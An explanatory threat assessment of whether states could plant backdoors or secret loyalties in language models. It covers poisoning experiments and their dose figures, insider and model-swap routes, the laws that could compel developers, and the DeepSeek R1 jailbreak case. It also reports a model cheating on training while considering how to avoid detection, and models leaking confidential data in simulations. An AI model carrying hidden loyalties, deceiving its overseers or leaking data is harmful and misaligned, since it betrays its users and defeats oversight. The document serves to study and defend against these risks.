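# Could states build language models with hidden malicious behaviour? A threat assessment

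## What is a stealthy malicious language model, and how is such a threat assessed?

A large language model is a computer system that produces text, including code, by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models, and so do coding agents, which write, test and change software with little supervision. A stealthy malicious language model does this work normally while hiding a harmful behaviour that someone deliberately put there. A government or intelligence service can use such a model to act inside another country's offices, companies and weapons. No state has been publicly confirmed to have done this, although one person could afford the simplest versions of the technique.

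Governments have reason to care about this threat because they already depend on language models. In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for its staff. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's statement that, by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million used it almost daily. The count is uncertain, because *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher one a day later. The department plans to put frontier models, the most capable ones available, on its secret and top-secret networks. Some classified work already appears to rely on commercial models, since *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a hurried change of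 supplier.

AI-enabled software also supports the use of force. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting, grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. A Pentagon official said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The figure shows how much targeting now runs through such software, but because Maven combines many tools, it is not evidence that a language model picked any target.

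Other countries also depend on language models, including foreign ones. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that China's military has asked suppliers for systems that run DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models, for uses from cyber training to medical records. It also reports that the American company Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers have trained domestic systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A model's country of origin helps to show who would have had the chance to tamper with it, but doesn't prove whether anyone did.

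### How training produces behaviour

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, a program feeds the model a very large collection of text, trillions of words and word fragments for the biggest models, and the model predicts each next fragment. The program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine its output, to improve that prediction. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text, from a legal brief to a database query, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one by further adjusting the same weights, using example conversations and people's ratings of the model's answers. The company may then keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone may download, run and modify.

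In ordinary software, a programmer who wants to let a spy in has to add code that does so, and a reviewer who reads the source code can find it, at least in principle. No one writes a language model's behaviour down as instructions, so its weights contain no such code. Each behaviour depends on a great many weights, and each weight plays a part in many behaviours. The intelligence scholar Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, describes a model's internal activity as numerical patterns that people cannot normally read, though researchers have begun to translate parts of them into words.

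An attacker can change a model's behaviour by placing chosen material in its training data, which is called data poisoning. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that security tools can flag altered code, whereas poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace in the finished system.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

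A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model and that stays dormant until a particular condition, called the trigger, occurs. What the model then does is called the payload. A trigger may be a phrase or a circumstance, such as signs that the model is working for a certain government. Without the trigger, the model behaves like one that has not been tampered with, so a tester who never produces the trigger sees nothing wrong.

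Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional case set in late 2028, when coding agents match a skilled engineer and write roughly 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence operatives steal the credentials of engineers at a leading AI company and plant poisoned material in public code collections, and the material passes into the company's next coding agent. The agent writes sound software for most customers, but when it detects signs of an American software environment (the trigger), it adds subtle security flaws (the payload), few enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use the code, and Chinese intelligence exploits the flaws to take control of financial, military and industrial systems. The company's researchers discover the backdoor nine months later. By then nobody can tell the safe code from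 the compromised code, and government and industry have to rewrite years of work.

The choice of countries is incidental, and any state with a capable intelligence service could play either role. Part of the premise has come true early. Banerjee and Aarne note that, according to the creator of the coding tool Claude Code, AI wrote all of his own code contributions in December 2025. Other parts are harder to accept. The operation works only if the poisoned data gets through the company's screening and then changes the model as intended, and Banerjee and Aarne say that attackers who poison public data cannot precisely control either outcome.

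*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed disposition, deliberately instilled in a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. It calls that actor the principal, and the candidates include hostile states and AI company executives. The definition excludes preferences that a developer publishes in its rules for the model, because the public can see them and object. It also excludes unwanted goals that emerge in training without anybody intending them, which may be dangerous but serve no particular actor. Kwon and colleagues think defenders can benefit somewhat from the fact that a loyalty has to favour someone, because they can list the possible principals.

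### Sabotage, subversion and the three grades

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse, for example by making it less intelligent or wasteful of computing power. They think developers would notice most sabotage through routine performance tests, and they doubt that states would invest much in it at current levels of AI capability. Subversion makes the model work for the attacker, and they sort it into three grades.

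Systematic ideological bias is the mildest grade. The model favours a government's views wherever they come up, so evaluators can detect the bias by asking repeatedly about sensitive topics. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek covertly manipulates its model's answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The accusation comes from the legislature of a rival state, and a bias required by public law is at most partly secret. The example still fits this grade because models are graded by their behaviour, regardless of who is responsible for it.

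Basic backdoors come next. They include the 2028 coding agent and a real case from 2025. A security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model, and users could afterwards get past the model's safety guardrails. The payload was modest and served no government, but the attack had the same structure.

Banerjee and Aarne rank sophisticated secret loyalties highest. A model with such a loyalty needs no fixed trigger and works towards the attacker's goals across many situations. For example, an assistant in a foreign ministry might draft honest briefs on nearly everything, but weaken the ministry's position in talks with one country whenever the change is likely to go unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their time lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness for this, but might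 soon acquire them. That judgement is quickly becoming outdated. Graves reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its internal activity showed it considering how to avoid detection. The model was not acting for an attacker, but the episode involved the kind of concealment a sophisticated loyalty would need.

Whether an attack produces a basic backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty depends mostly on how capable the model is. Banerjee and Aarne observe that the attacker's method may be identical in both cases, and that poisoning which produces a crude bias in a weak model could produce scheming in a more capable one. The same technique can therefore become more dangerous as models improve, even if attackers don't refine it.

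Kwon and colleagues replace the single ladder with two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to a continuous assessment of the context by the model. Action space breadth runs from one act fixed in advance to whatever the model judges useful to its principal. Applied to a coding agent, the extremes look like this:

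| | The attacker fixes the action | The model selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | Adds one kind of flaw when it meets a set condition | Does whatever would help the principal, but only once the condition occurs |
| **Continuous assessment** | Watches every task for a good moment to add the same kind of flaw | Watches every task and picks both the moment and the means |

Kwon and colleagues count all four as secret loyalties, provided that they serve a principal and stay undisclosed. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for something close to the bottom right. Kwon and colleagues write that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models, and that these evade black-box audits, which examine a model only through its answers. Banerjee and Aarne called secret loyalty a future danger, but they were writing about the broad kind, so the two claims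 don't conflict. For an attacker, a narrow trigger and a fixed action are predictable, while a model free to choose when and how to act can exploit opportunities nobody foresaw but may also misjudge one and expose the operation.

### What a state could gain

In the 2028 story, the attacker wants flawed code because it can weaken many systems at once. An intelligence service that breaks into computer systems one at a time has to find a weakness in each, and defenders keep fixing those weaknesses. If a few coding agents write most of a country's software, a single compromised agent can weaken thousands of systems with otherwise unrelated owners.

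A subverted model could also slant intelligence analysis. Graves reports that the CIA's deputy director said in April 2026 that within a couple of years the agency would have AI co-workers to "help draft key judgments". A model in that position selects and ranks reports before an analyst reads any of them. Graves compares it to Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who rose to run the anti-Soviet section of Britain's MI6. Besides stealing secrets, Philby was in a position to influence how MI6 understood the Soviet Union. A model could do similar damage without stating anything false, by giving an inconvenient report less weight.

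A state might also use such a model to obtain confidential data. Graves describes Anthropic's tests of 16 leading models in simulated companies, in which some models leaked confidential information even though nobody had planted a loyalty in them. A planted loyalty would direct such leaks to a chosen recipient. The model would also need a way to send the data out, which some buyers try to block. IANS reports that one Chinese military project required its models to run on an internal network without internet access. Such isolation does little against flawed code or slanted analysis, which cause harm inside the network.

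A malicious model could make a weapon fail when it detects a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe an autonomous drone that works normally in testing but does not engage any target that carries a certain visual marker. The state operating the drone might discover the fault only in battle. The drone's model would interpret images as well as, or instead of, text, but it would learn from data in the same way as a language model.

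### Capability, opportunity, intent and consequence

A threat assessment has to go beyond listing possible gains and answer four questions about a given state and target. Could the state build a hidden behaviour that works (capability)? Could it get that behaviour into a model the target uses (opportunity)? Would it decide to do so, given its other options and the penalty for being caught (intent)? How much harm would follow (consequence)? Banerjee and Aarne use similar criteria, profiling attackers by motivation, technical skill, resources, access and the penalty for discovery.

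The answers to the first three questions multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has a 90% chance of being able to build a certain backdoor, a 50% chance of getting it into the right model if it tries, and a 5% chance of deciding to try in a given year. The chance of a successful attack that year is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05, or a little over 2%. Certainty that it could build the backdoor would raise this only to 2.5%, while doubling the chance that it decides to try would double the result. Laboratory studies of backdoors mostly provide evidence about the 90% figure, and an assessor who looked only at that figure would badly overestimate the threat.

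Real attackers show the same unevenness. Pliny the Liberator had the skill and the opportunity, but the harm was small. Terrorist groups may have the intent, but Banerjee and Aarne expect their limited resources to confine them to crude attacks. They don't count criminal gangs among the main suspects because ransomware and theft pay better. They consider states the most likely attackers because states have the incentives and resources, and have carried out sabotage before, as with Stuxnet, the malware used against a nuclear programme. These earlier cases support the argument only by analogy, since they show that states have sabotaged important technology but not that they have chosen this method.

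Consequence measures the size of the loss, while the other three measure its likelihood. A 2% risk of having to rewrite a country's software may deserve more money than a 50% risk of a chatbot that includes some propaganda in its answers. The four answers also affect one another. A state that badly wants access will spend years creating the opportunity, and one that expects exposure and retaliation may drop the idea however skilled its engineers are.

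### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence services distinguish between likelihood and confidence when they make estimates like these. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and confidence describes how good the grounds for that estimate are. *ICD 203*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) directive that sets the rule for American analysts, bases confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) uses a Probability Yardstick of standard phrases to express likelihood and Analytical Confidence Ratings to express confidence. The ratings can also indicate how easily a judgement might change.

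Two judgements can give the same likelihood but warrant different levels of confidence. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is one in six, and no further information about the die will change that. An analyst might also put the chance that a state runs a secret poisoning programme at one in six, but have to revise it the next day if a defector comes forward. The National Intelligence University records that senior officials were confused by assessments that put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence.

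In their report on China's military purchases, for example, the House committees expressed "moderate confidence" that visits to the AI developer Zhipu by people linked to a Chinese military cyber unit indicated a channel between the two, IANS reports. "Moderate confidence" describes how well supported the committees' judgment was, not how likely it was that a channel existed. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed, so inferring that a model was tampered with goes beyond their finding.

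The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* tell analysts to separate judgements that rest on information from those that rest only on assumptions. Much of the writing about this threat consists of judgements based on assumptions. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, for instance, forecasts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated. That is a reasonable expectation about opportunity, but an assessor should label it as an expectation. The lack of a confirmed public case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful operation of this kind would stay hidden. It also leaves any estimate of likelihood, high or low, with little to support it.

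## By what routes could a state put a hidden behaviour into a model?

How a state could tamper with a model depends on its access to the company that trains it. A government may have power over a developer in its own country, or it may have an agent inside a foreign developer or a way into that developer's network. Without any of these, it can still publish material on the internet in the hope that developers will train on it, or alter a copy of an open-weight model after release.

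### Compelling or directing a developer

A developer that cooperates with its own government can provide everything needed to plant a hidden behaviour, including the training data, the computers and control over the tests that a model must pass before release. The government can specify the behaviour it wants, check that it works and have the developer correct it. Security staff have no break-in to discover, so secrecy depends on the people involved keeping quiet. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. A government might therefore need help from only a few executives. An engineer who finds unexplained data or an unexplained training run could still expose the operation.

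If the developer is unwilling, the government needs a way to compel it. Legislators in China, Britain and the United States wrote the laws that come closest to providing one without language models in mind, and none of those laws expressly covers an order to hide a behaviour in a model.

The *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets (Article 7). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. Their officers may also enter restricted premises, question people, inspect files and requisition communications equipment and buildings. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Formally, agencies may not exceed their powers, infringe the legitimate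 rights of organisations or disclose trade secrets, and people may report those that do. No article mentions altering a product, so an order to plant a backdoor would have to rest on the general duty to assist.

Scholars dispute how far that duty extends. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads the law as a move from "defense" to "offense" that requires citizens and companies to help China gather intelligence as well as guard against foreign spies. Tanner notes that the law doesn't define intelligence work, gives no explicit right to refuse and doesn't distinguish obstruction from failure to help. Jeremy Daum, writing for China Law Translate in 2024, doubted that Article 7 was meant to require active participation in gathering information. The penalties apply only to obstruction, and Article 11 describes the intelligence as information about foreign-linked threats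 to China. Even so, Daum thought companies would find a direct request from the security services hard to resist.

A draft of the law from May 2017 listed enterprises among those who must help, but the final text refers only to organisations. Tanner sees this change as a softening, though one that may bring companies little practical relief. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from Sweden's national China centre, interprets it as a deliberate choice to include every kind of organisation. On Carlsson's reading, the law covers foreign companies' operations inside China but not their parent companies abroad, and it can reach the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

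The telecoms company Huawei has disputed this. In a statement quoted in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, it said that Chinese law gives the government no authority to make telecoms firms install backdoors. Huawei relied partly on a 2018 opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questions the firm's independence because its managing partner holds a Communist Party post. It adds that a supporting review by Clifford Chance carried a disclaimer that the review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

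Carlsson argues that, whatever the statute requires, Chinese companies find it hard to refuse the authorities because of the balance of power between them. An assessor can reasonably conclude that the Chinese government could obtain a developer's cooperation if it wanted to, though the law is not evidence that it has asked for it.

British law sets out the procedure in much more detail. Under Part 9 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister may order a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security. These steps can include providing services that help an intelligence agency to work more securely or effectively. The operator must comply with this order, called a national security notice, and needs permission to reveal that it exists. A minister can also give operators, including those abroad, a technical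 capability notice, which requires them to maintain the ability to help with warrants, for instance by removing encryption they have applied.

A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve either kind of notice after reviewing whether it is necessary and proportionate. The minister must first consult the operator and consider cost and technical feasibility. The notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it. An operator that objects can ask for a review and need not comply with the disputed part during that review. A national security notice can't replace a warrant for any step that would otherwise need one.

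The wording is broad enough that a minister might try to order a change to a model. But these powers apply to an AI developer only if it counts as a telecommunications operator, and the sections that create the notices don't mention AI. A company that runs an online chatbot would probably qualify more easily than one that only publishes model weights. A hidden behaviour that copied users' data would probably need a warrant as well as a notice.

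The closest test in the United States came in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Act clearly lets the president make companies fill government orders first. It also lets the president make companies accept contracts and decide how they allocate their services, but these broader powers remain largely untested.

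Rozenshtein finds arguments on both sides of whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to force a company to retrain a model. The Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, and some federal agencies hold that they can demand products a company doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant such a power clearly, and the regulations by default let companies reject orders for items they don't supply. Rozenshtein also cites the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused on the ground that Congress had chosen not to grant the authority. The Act would give the government a firmer legal basis than the FBI had. But forced retraining might violate the company's freedom of speech if courts regard training decisions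 as editorial choices.

An expert quoted by Courthouse News said the government had never used the Act to force a company to provide a product it considered unsafe. By the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, according to Lawfare. The extension then in force ran only through September 2026, so Congress would have to renew the Act for it to be used after that.

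The dispute also concerned a model for the government's own use. An order to hide a behaviour in a product for other customers would require a much broader reading of the Act, and the company might well fight it in public, as Anthropic did. But a government can also influence a company without a formal order. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. Carlsson makes a similar point about China.

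### Insiders and intruders

A state that has no power over a developer can recruit one of the developer's employees or break into its network. The state's own laws sometimes help it recruit. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese citizens who work for American companies in China to assist Chinese intelligence services (NCSC, 2023).

Inside access matters most in post-training, because most post-training data comes from private sources. Banerjee and Aarne expect poisoning this data to succeed more often than poisoning public data, since an insider can study how the company filters its data. They also suspect that companies check post-training data less strictly because they worry more about poison from the internet than from their own staff. A state could instead insert poison through outside firms that supply training data.

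An insider has less control than a government working with the whole company. Most employees handle only part of a model's development, and later training by colleagues may weaken or remove the planted behaviour. Planting the behaviour also leaves evidence, such as login records and altered datasets. Reviewers can fairly easily spot poisoned examples that contain a visible trigger, but more sophisticated poison is harder to catch. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which an AI reviewer that had been told exactly how the attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

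An intruder might instead prepare an altered model elsewhere and substitute it for the company's genuine file. This gives the attacker more control than tampering with the company's data, because the attacker can test the altered model beforehand, but it requires the ability to change files where the company stores or runs its finished models. Banerjee and Aarne, who call this a model swap, think the best defence is to compare a digital fingerprint of the file with one recorded earlier. The comparison is much harder during training, when the constantly changing weights leave no fixed version to check against. A matching fingerprint also proves only that the file hasn't changed since the earlier fingerprint was recorded, and the model may already have been compromised by then.

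Cruder changes to the weights are easier to find. Adding random noise, for example, makes the model's error jump, which engineers can see by comparing the model with the copies they save throughout training.

The developer's own security staff and engineers are the most likely to notice an infiltration. Customers would have little chance, since they don't see the logs or the training data.

### Poisoning public data

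A state with no access to a developer can publish material that the developer may later collect. Some large collections of captioned images were distributed as lists of web addresses, so anyone who bought an expired domain on a list could change what later users downloaded. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) estimated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two such collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. The paper also described how an attacker could exploit collections built from periodic snapshots of sites anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia.

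The researchers told the maintainers of the affected collections and recommended defences, so the $60 figure reflects the weaknesses of particular datasets at that time, not the price of a backdoor in a current language model. The money would have bought a place in the data, with no guarantee that any model trained on it would learn what the attacker wanted.

Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning training data from outside the developer a "spray and pray" operation, because the developer may filter the material out or never select it for training. They doubt that such an indirect method could produce a sophisticated secret loyalty, which may need much more precise changes.

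Filtering makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. They assume that about 287,000 poisoned tokens would be enough to plant a backdoor, as in experiments on much smaller models. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still less than 0.0003% of the total. The calculation depends on the assumption that a very large model would respond like a small one. It also ignores the harmless text that a real filter that strict would discard, which would be a good deal.

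The attacker can't choose the recipient either. Developers in many countries collect the same public text and code, so poison meant for a foreign company could end up in a model that the attacker's own government uses. The poison also stays public, so the developer, a dataset maintainer or an independent researcher might find it. Finding it would not necessarily identify the state, which could have posted it under false names.

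### The DeepSeek R1 case

Banerjee and Aarne's main real example of poisoning by outsiders is a 2025 case involving DeepSeek R1. Pliny the Liberator keeps a public repository of jailbreaks, instructions that get models past their safety guardrails, for more than 25 models. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that R1 dropped its usual restrictions when a request mentioned Pliny's work, even though the model was offline. They conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository. The timing fits a prediction from a July 2024 online discussion that planted text would take about six months to affect new models.

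Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator base this conclusion entirely on the model's answers, without training data or confirmation from DeepSeek. R1 might have learned about Pliny's jailbreaks from other websites, or its guardrails might have been so weak that many similar requests would have worked. A tester could check the second possibility by replacing Pliny's name with an invented one, but the post reports no such comparison. Both writers also had an interest in the result, since Pliny owned the repository and Figueroa worked for 0DIN, which sells AI security services. Banerjee and Aarne treat the case as an established backdoor, but they cite only this post for it.

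Observers can easily mistake the cause of such episodes. When Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics, some people described the result as data poisoning, but Pliny's own explanation was that the model's search tool had fetched text planted online months earlier. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, the security researcher Vitaly Simonovich classifies this as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it reads while working. It would be data poisoning only if the model had learned from the planted text during training. The argument that R1 was poisoned therefore depends heavily on the claim that it was offline.

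Even if DeepSeek did train on the repository, R1's behaviour would only partly fit the definition of a backdoor. The behaviour stayed dormant until a particular request activated it, but a backdoor also has to be deliberate. People use public jailbreaks directly in prompts, so the repository's existence doesn't show that anyone intended to influence R1's training. The behaviour also wasn't a secret loyalty, since it helped whichever user asked. The case makes it plausible that public text can weaken a commercial model's guardrails, but it is poor evidence that an outsider can put a chosen behaviour into a chosen model.

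### Altered copies and their descendants

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can alter them without access to the developer. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists many who could do this. Some fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular job). Others publish adapters (small add-on files that change its behaviour), merge several models into one, or quantize a model (store its weights less precisely so it runs on cheaper hardware). A compromised download service could also replace the genuine file with an altered one.

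The tamperer has full control over the altered copy and can test it for as long as necessary. The difficulty is getting the target to use it. A ministry that wants the original weights and checks the file's fingerprint against the developer's will reject the altered copy. But an engineer who needs a version small enough to run on an office server may take one from a stranger. The developer's fingerprint is then little help, because a compressed model won't match it even if nobody has tampered with it.

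An altered model can then end up in products with other names. Suppose a software company downloads a compromised copy, fine-tunes it to answer insurance questions and sells it under its own brand. A hospital group buys the product and renames it for its staff. The fine-tuning may not have removed the backdoor, since Matsuoka cites experiments in which such behaviour survived some later training. If somebody exposes the tampering, the hospital may not realise that its own system is built on the compromised copy.

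Renaming also makes a product's nationality a poor guide to its safety. An American product might contain a Chinese model that someone in a third country altered. Matsuoka argues that users should instead judge each specific model file by its lineage and behaviour.

A model can also inherit traits from another model's output. Banerjee and Aarne describe research on subliminal learning, in which a model acquired a trait by training on another model's text, even though the text had no apparent connection with the trait. The effect appeared only when both models descended from the same base model. The Chinese military researchers who trained domestic systems on output from OpenAI and Anthropic would face little risk of this if their systems had a different base. A company that uses one version of its model to write training data for the next would have more reason to worry. The original experiments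 tested simple traits, such as a favourite animal, and a complex loyalty may not transfer.

Someone who controls the software around a model can produce similar hidden behaviour without changing the model's weights, by placing instructions in an agent's stored memory, plug-ins or settings. Like a backdoor in the weights, these instructions can stay inactive until a particular condition occurs. Matsuoka separates the two because they need different remedies. For instance, replacing the model would leave a malicious plug-in in place.

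### The four routes compared

| Route | Access needed | Control over the result | Traces | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compelling or directing a developer** | Legal or informal power over the company | High, because the developer can test and correct the behaviour | Orders, training records and the memories of staff | Employees, officials who approve the order, and auditors if the company admits them |
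| **Insider or intrusion** | A recruited employee or supplier, or a way into the network | Moderate, or high if the attacker replaces the finished model | Login records, altered data and mismatched fingerprints | Security staff and engineers |
| **Poisoning public data** | The ability to publish online | Low | The planted text and the accounts that posted it | Developers, dataset maintainers and outside researchers |
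| **Altering a released copy** | A copy of the open weights | High over the copy, low over who uses it | Differences from the original and the publisher's account | Download services, users and the original developer |

A state can also combine routes. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, the operatives break into the company to learn how it filters its data, then plant material in public repositories. The break-in gives them some of the precision that outsiders usually lack when they poison training data. An investigator who later examined the data would trace the poisoned material to an ordinary public source.

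The available routes depend on which model the target uses. If a foreign ministry relies on a closed model from a company in its own country, a hostile state can't compel the developer or publish an altered copy, so it has to infiltrate the company or poison public data. If the ministry runs an open-weight model from the hostile state, that state could have compelled the developer to insert the behaviour before release, but the ministry holds the weights and can have specialists examine them. The ministry would be most exposed if it used a closed model running on servers in the hostile state, because the developer could change the model at any time, even for that one customer, and the ministry couldn't inspect the weights.

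## What does it take, and what can a state do that an individual cannot?

One person with a modest budget can publish poisoned text or alter an open-weight model. That may be enough to plant a simple backdoor, which researchers have done with a few hundred documents. Planting a behaviour that serves a government for years, in a model that a careful target uses, takes people, access and time that few organisations other than states have.

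### How little poison a simple backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, and some earlier experiments used 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so if this were true, attackers would need the most poisoned text for the largest models, and those models would be fairly safe from anyone who could publish only a little.

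Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text to teach each model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

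The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

One person could write 250 documents by hand. If the attack had needed 0.1% of the text instead, the attacker would have had to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. Producing that many would take automation, and the attacker would also have to find somewhere to publish them all.

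Banerjee and Aarne's filtering example assumes documents shorter than the average that Souly and colleagues report. At that average length, the attacker would have to plant 420 million tokens instead of 287 million to get past the filter. That is still less than 0.0005% of the training text, so Banerjee and Aarne's argument holds.

The number of poisoned documents needed may stay constant because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed, so adding more clean post-training data is a poor defence against an insider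 who can slip in a few hundred examples.

These results don't show that 250 documents could compromise a current commercial model in a useful way. Gibberish is about the simplest payload possible and would be of little use to an intelligence service. The largest model tested was also small. Drawing on public estimates, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has about 5 trillion weights, nearly 400 times as many. When Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching model on more clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether any backdoor planted in pre-training would survive realistic post-training. Matsuoka therefore reads the study as making poisoning more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data.

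### Larger models and more harmful payloads

Banerjee and Aarne go further and write that models become easier to backdoor as they grow. They rely partly on *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), in which Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights on sets of 5,000 examples. In each set, 25 to 100 examples (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. One set taught models to comply with dangerous requests, another taught a political bias, and a third taught them to write insecure code under a specified condition.

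Larger models learned the dangerous compliance and the political bias faster. They also tended to learn the code backdoor faster, but after five passes through the data this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models mostly learned less from the poisoned data. When Bowen and colleagues excluded that family, the trend for the code backdoor also became significant, but a developer can't assume its own models will behave like the majority.

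The evidence that size makes backdoors easier is therefore weaker than Banerjee and Aarne suggest. Bowen and colleagues tested three behaviours, and their result was least certain for the code backdoor, which is the closest of the three to what a state might want. Souly and colleagues found that larger models needed about the same number of poisoned documents as smaller ones. Those documents make up a smaller share of a larger model's training data, so they are harder for a developer to find.

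In a more recent experiment, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on poisoned text. They then trained each model on clean data to be an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to run a command that would download and execute a program of the attacker's choosing. This payload would be valuable to an attacker because it could let them take over the user's machine.

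When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the backdoor survived all of post-training. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each request, since a real agent would meet the trigger many times, and counted a success if it produced the command at least once. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest agent succeeded on 93% of requests by this measure, and about 51% of the time on a single try. With the other trigger, the figures were about 10% and 2%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never produced the command without the trigger, so the developer would not have found the backdoor through routine testing.

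Smaller amounts of poison worked far less well. With 250 documents, the finished agents never produced the command. With 2,500, they produced it for at most 1.4% of requests within 32 tries. These documents were much shorter than those used by Souly and colleagues, at about 200 tokens each, but 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. The backdoor with a dangerous payload was therefore nearly useless, even with about as much poison as made the one with a trivial payload reliable.

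It is also unclear whether the constant number carries over to the harder task. When Hu and colleagues used 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large agents. Each figure comes from one training run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied widely, from 24% to 84% in one case. Repeating the low-dose runs might therefore give quite different results.

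At the 0.1% dose that worked well, the attacker needed about half a million short documents for a collection of 100 billion tokens. If a frontier model with 100 trillion tokens of training text required the same percentage, it would take 500 million documents. An individual would struggle to publish that many unnoticed. The requirement may be far lower, since success at a fixed percentage rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. They are extrapolating from models of 4 billion weights. The 13-billion-weight model that Souly and colleagues trained still appears to be the largest in any published pre-training experiment of this kind.

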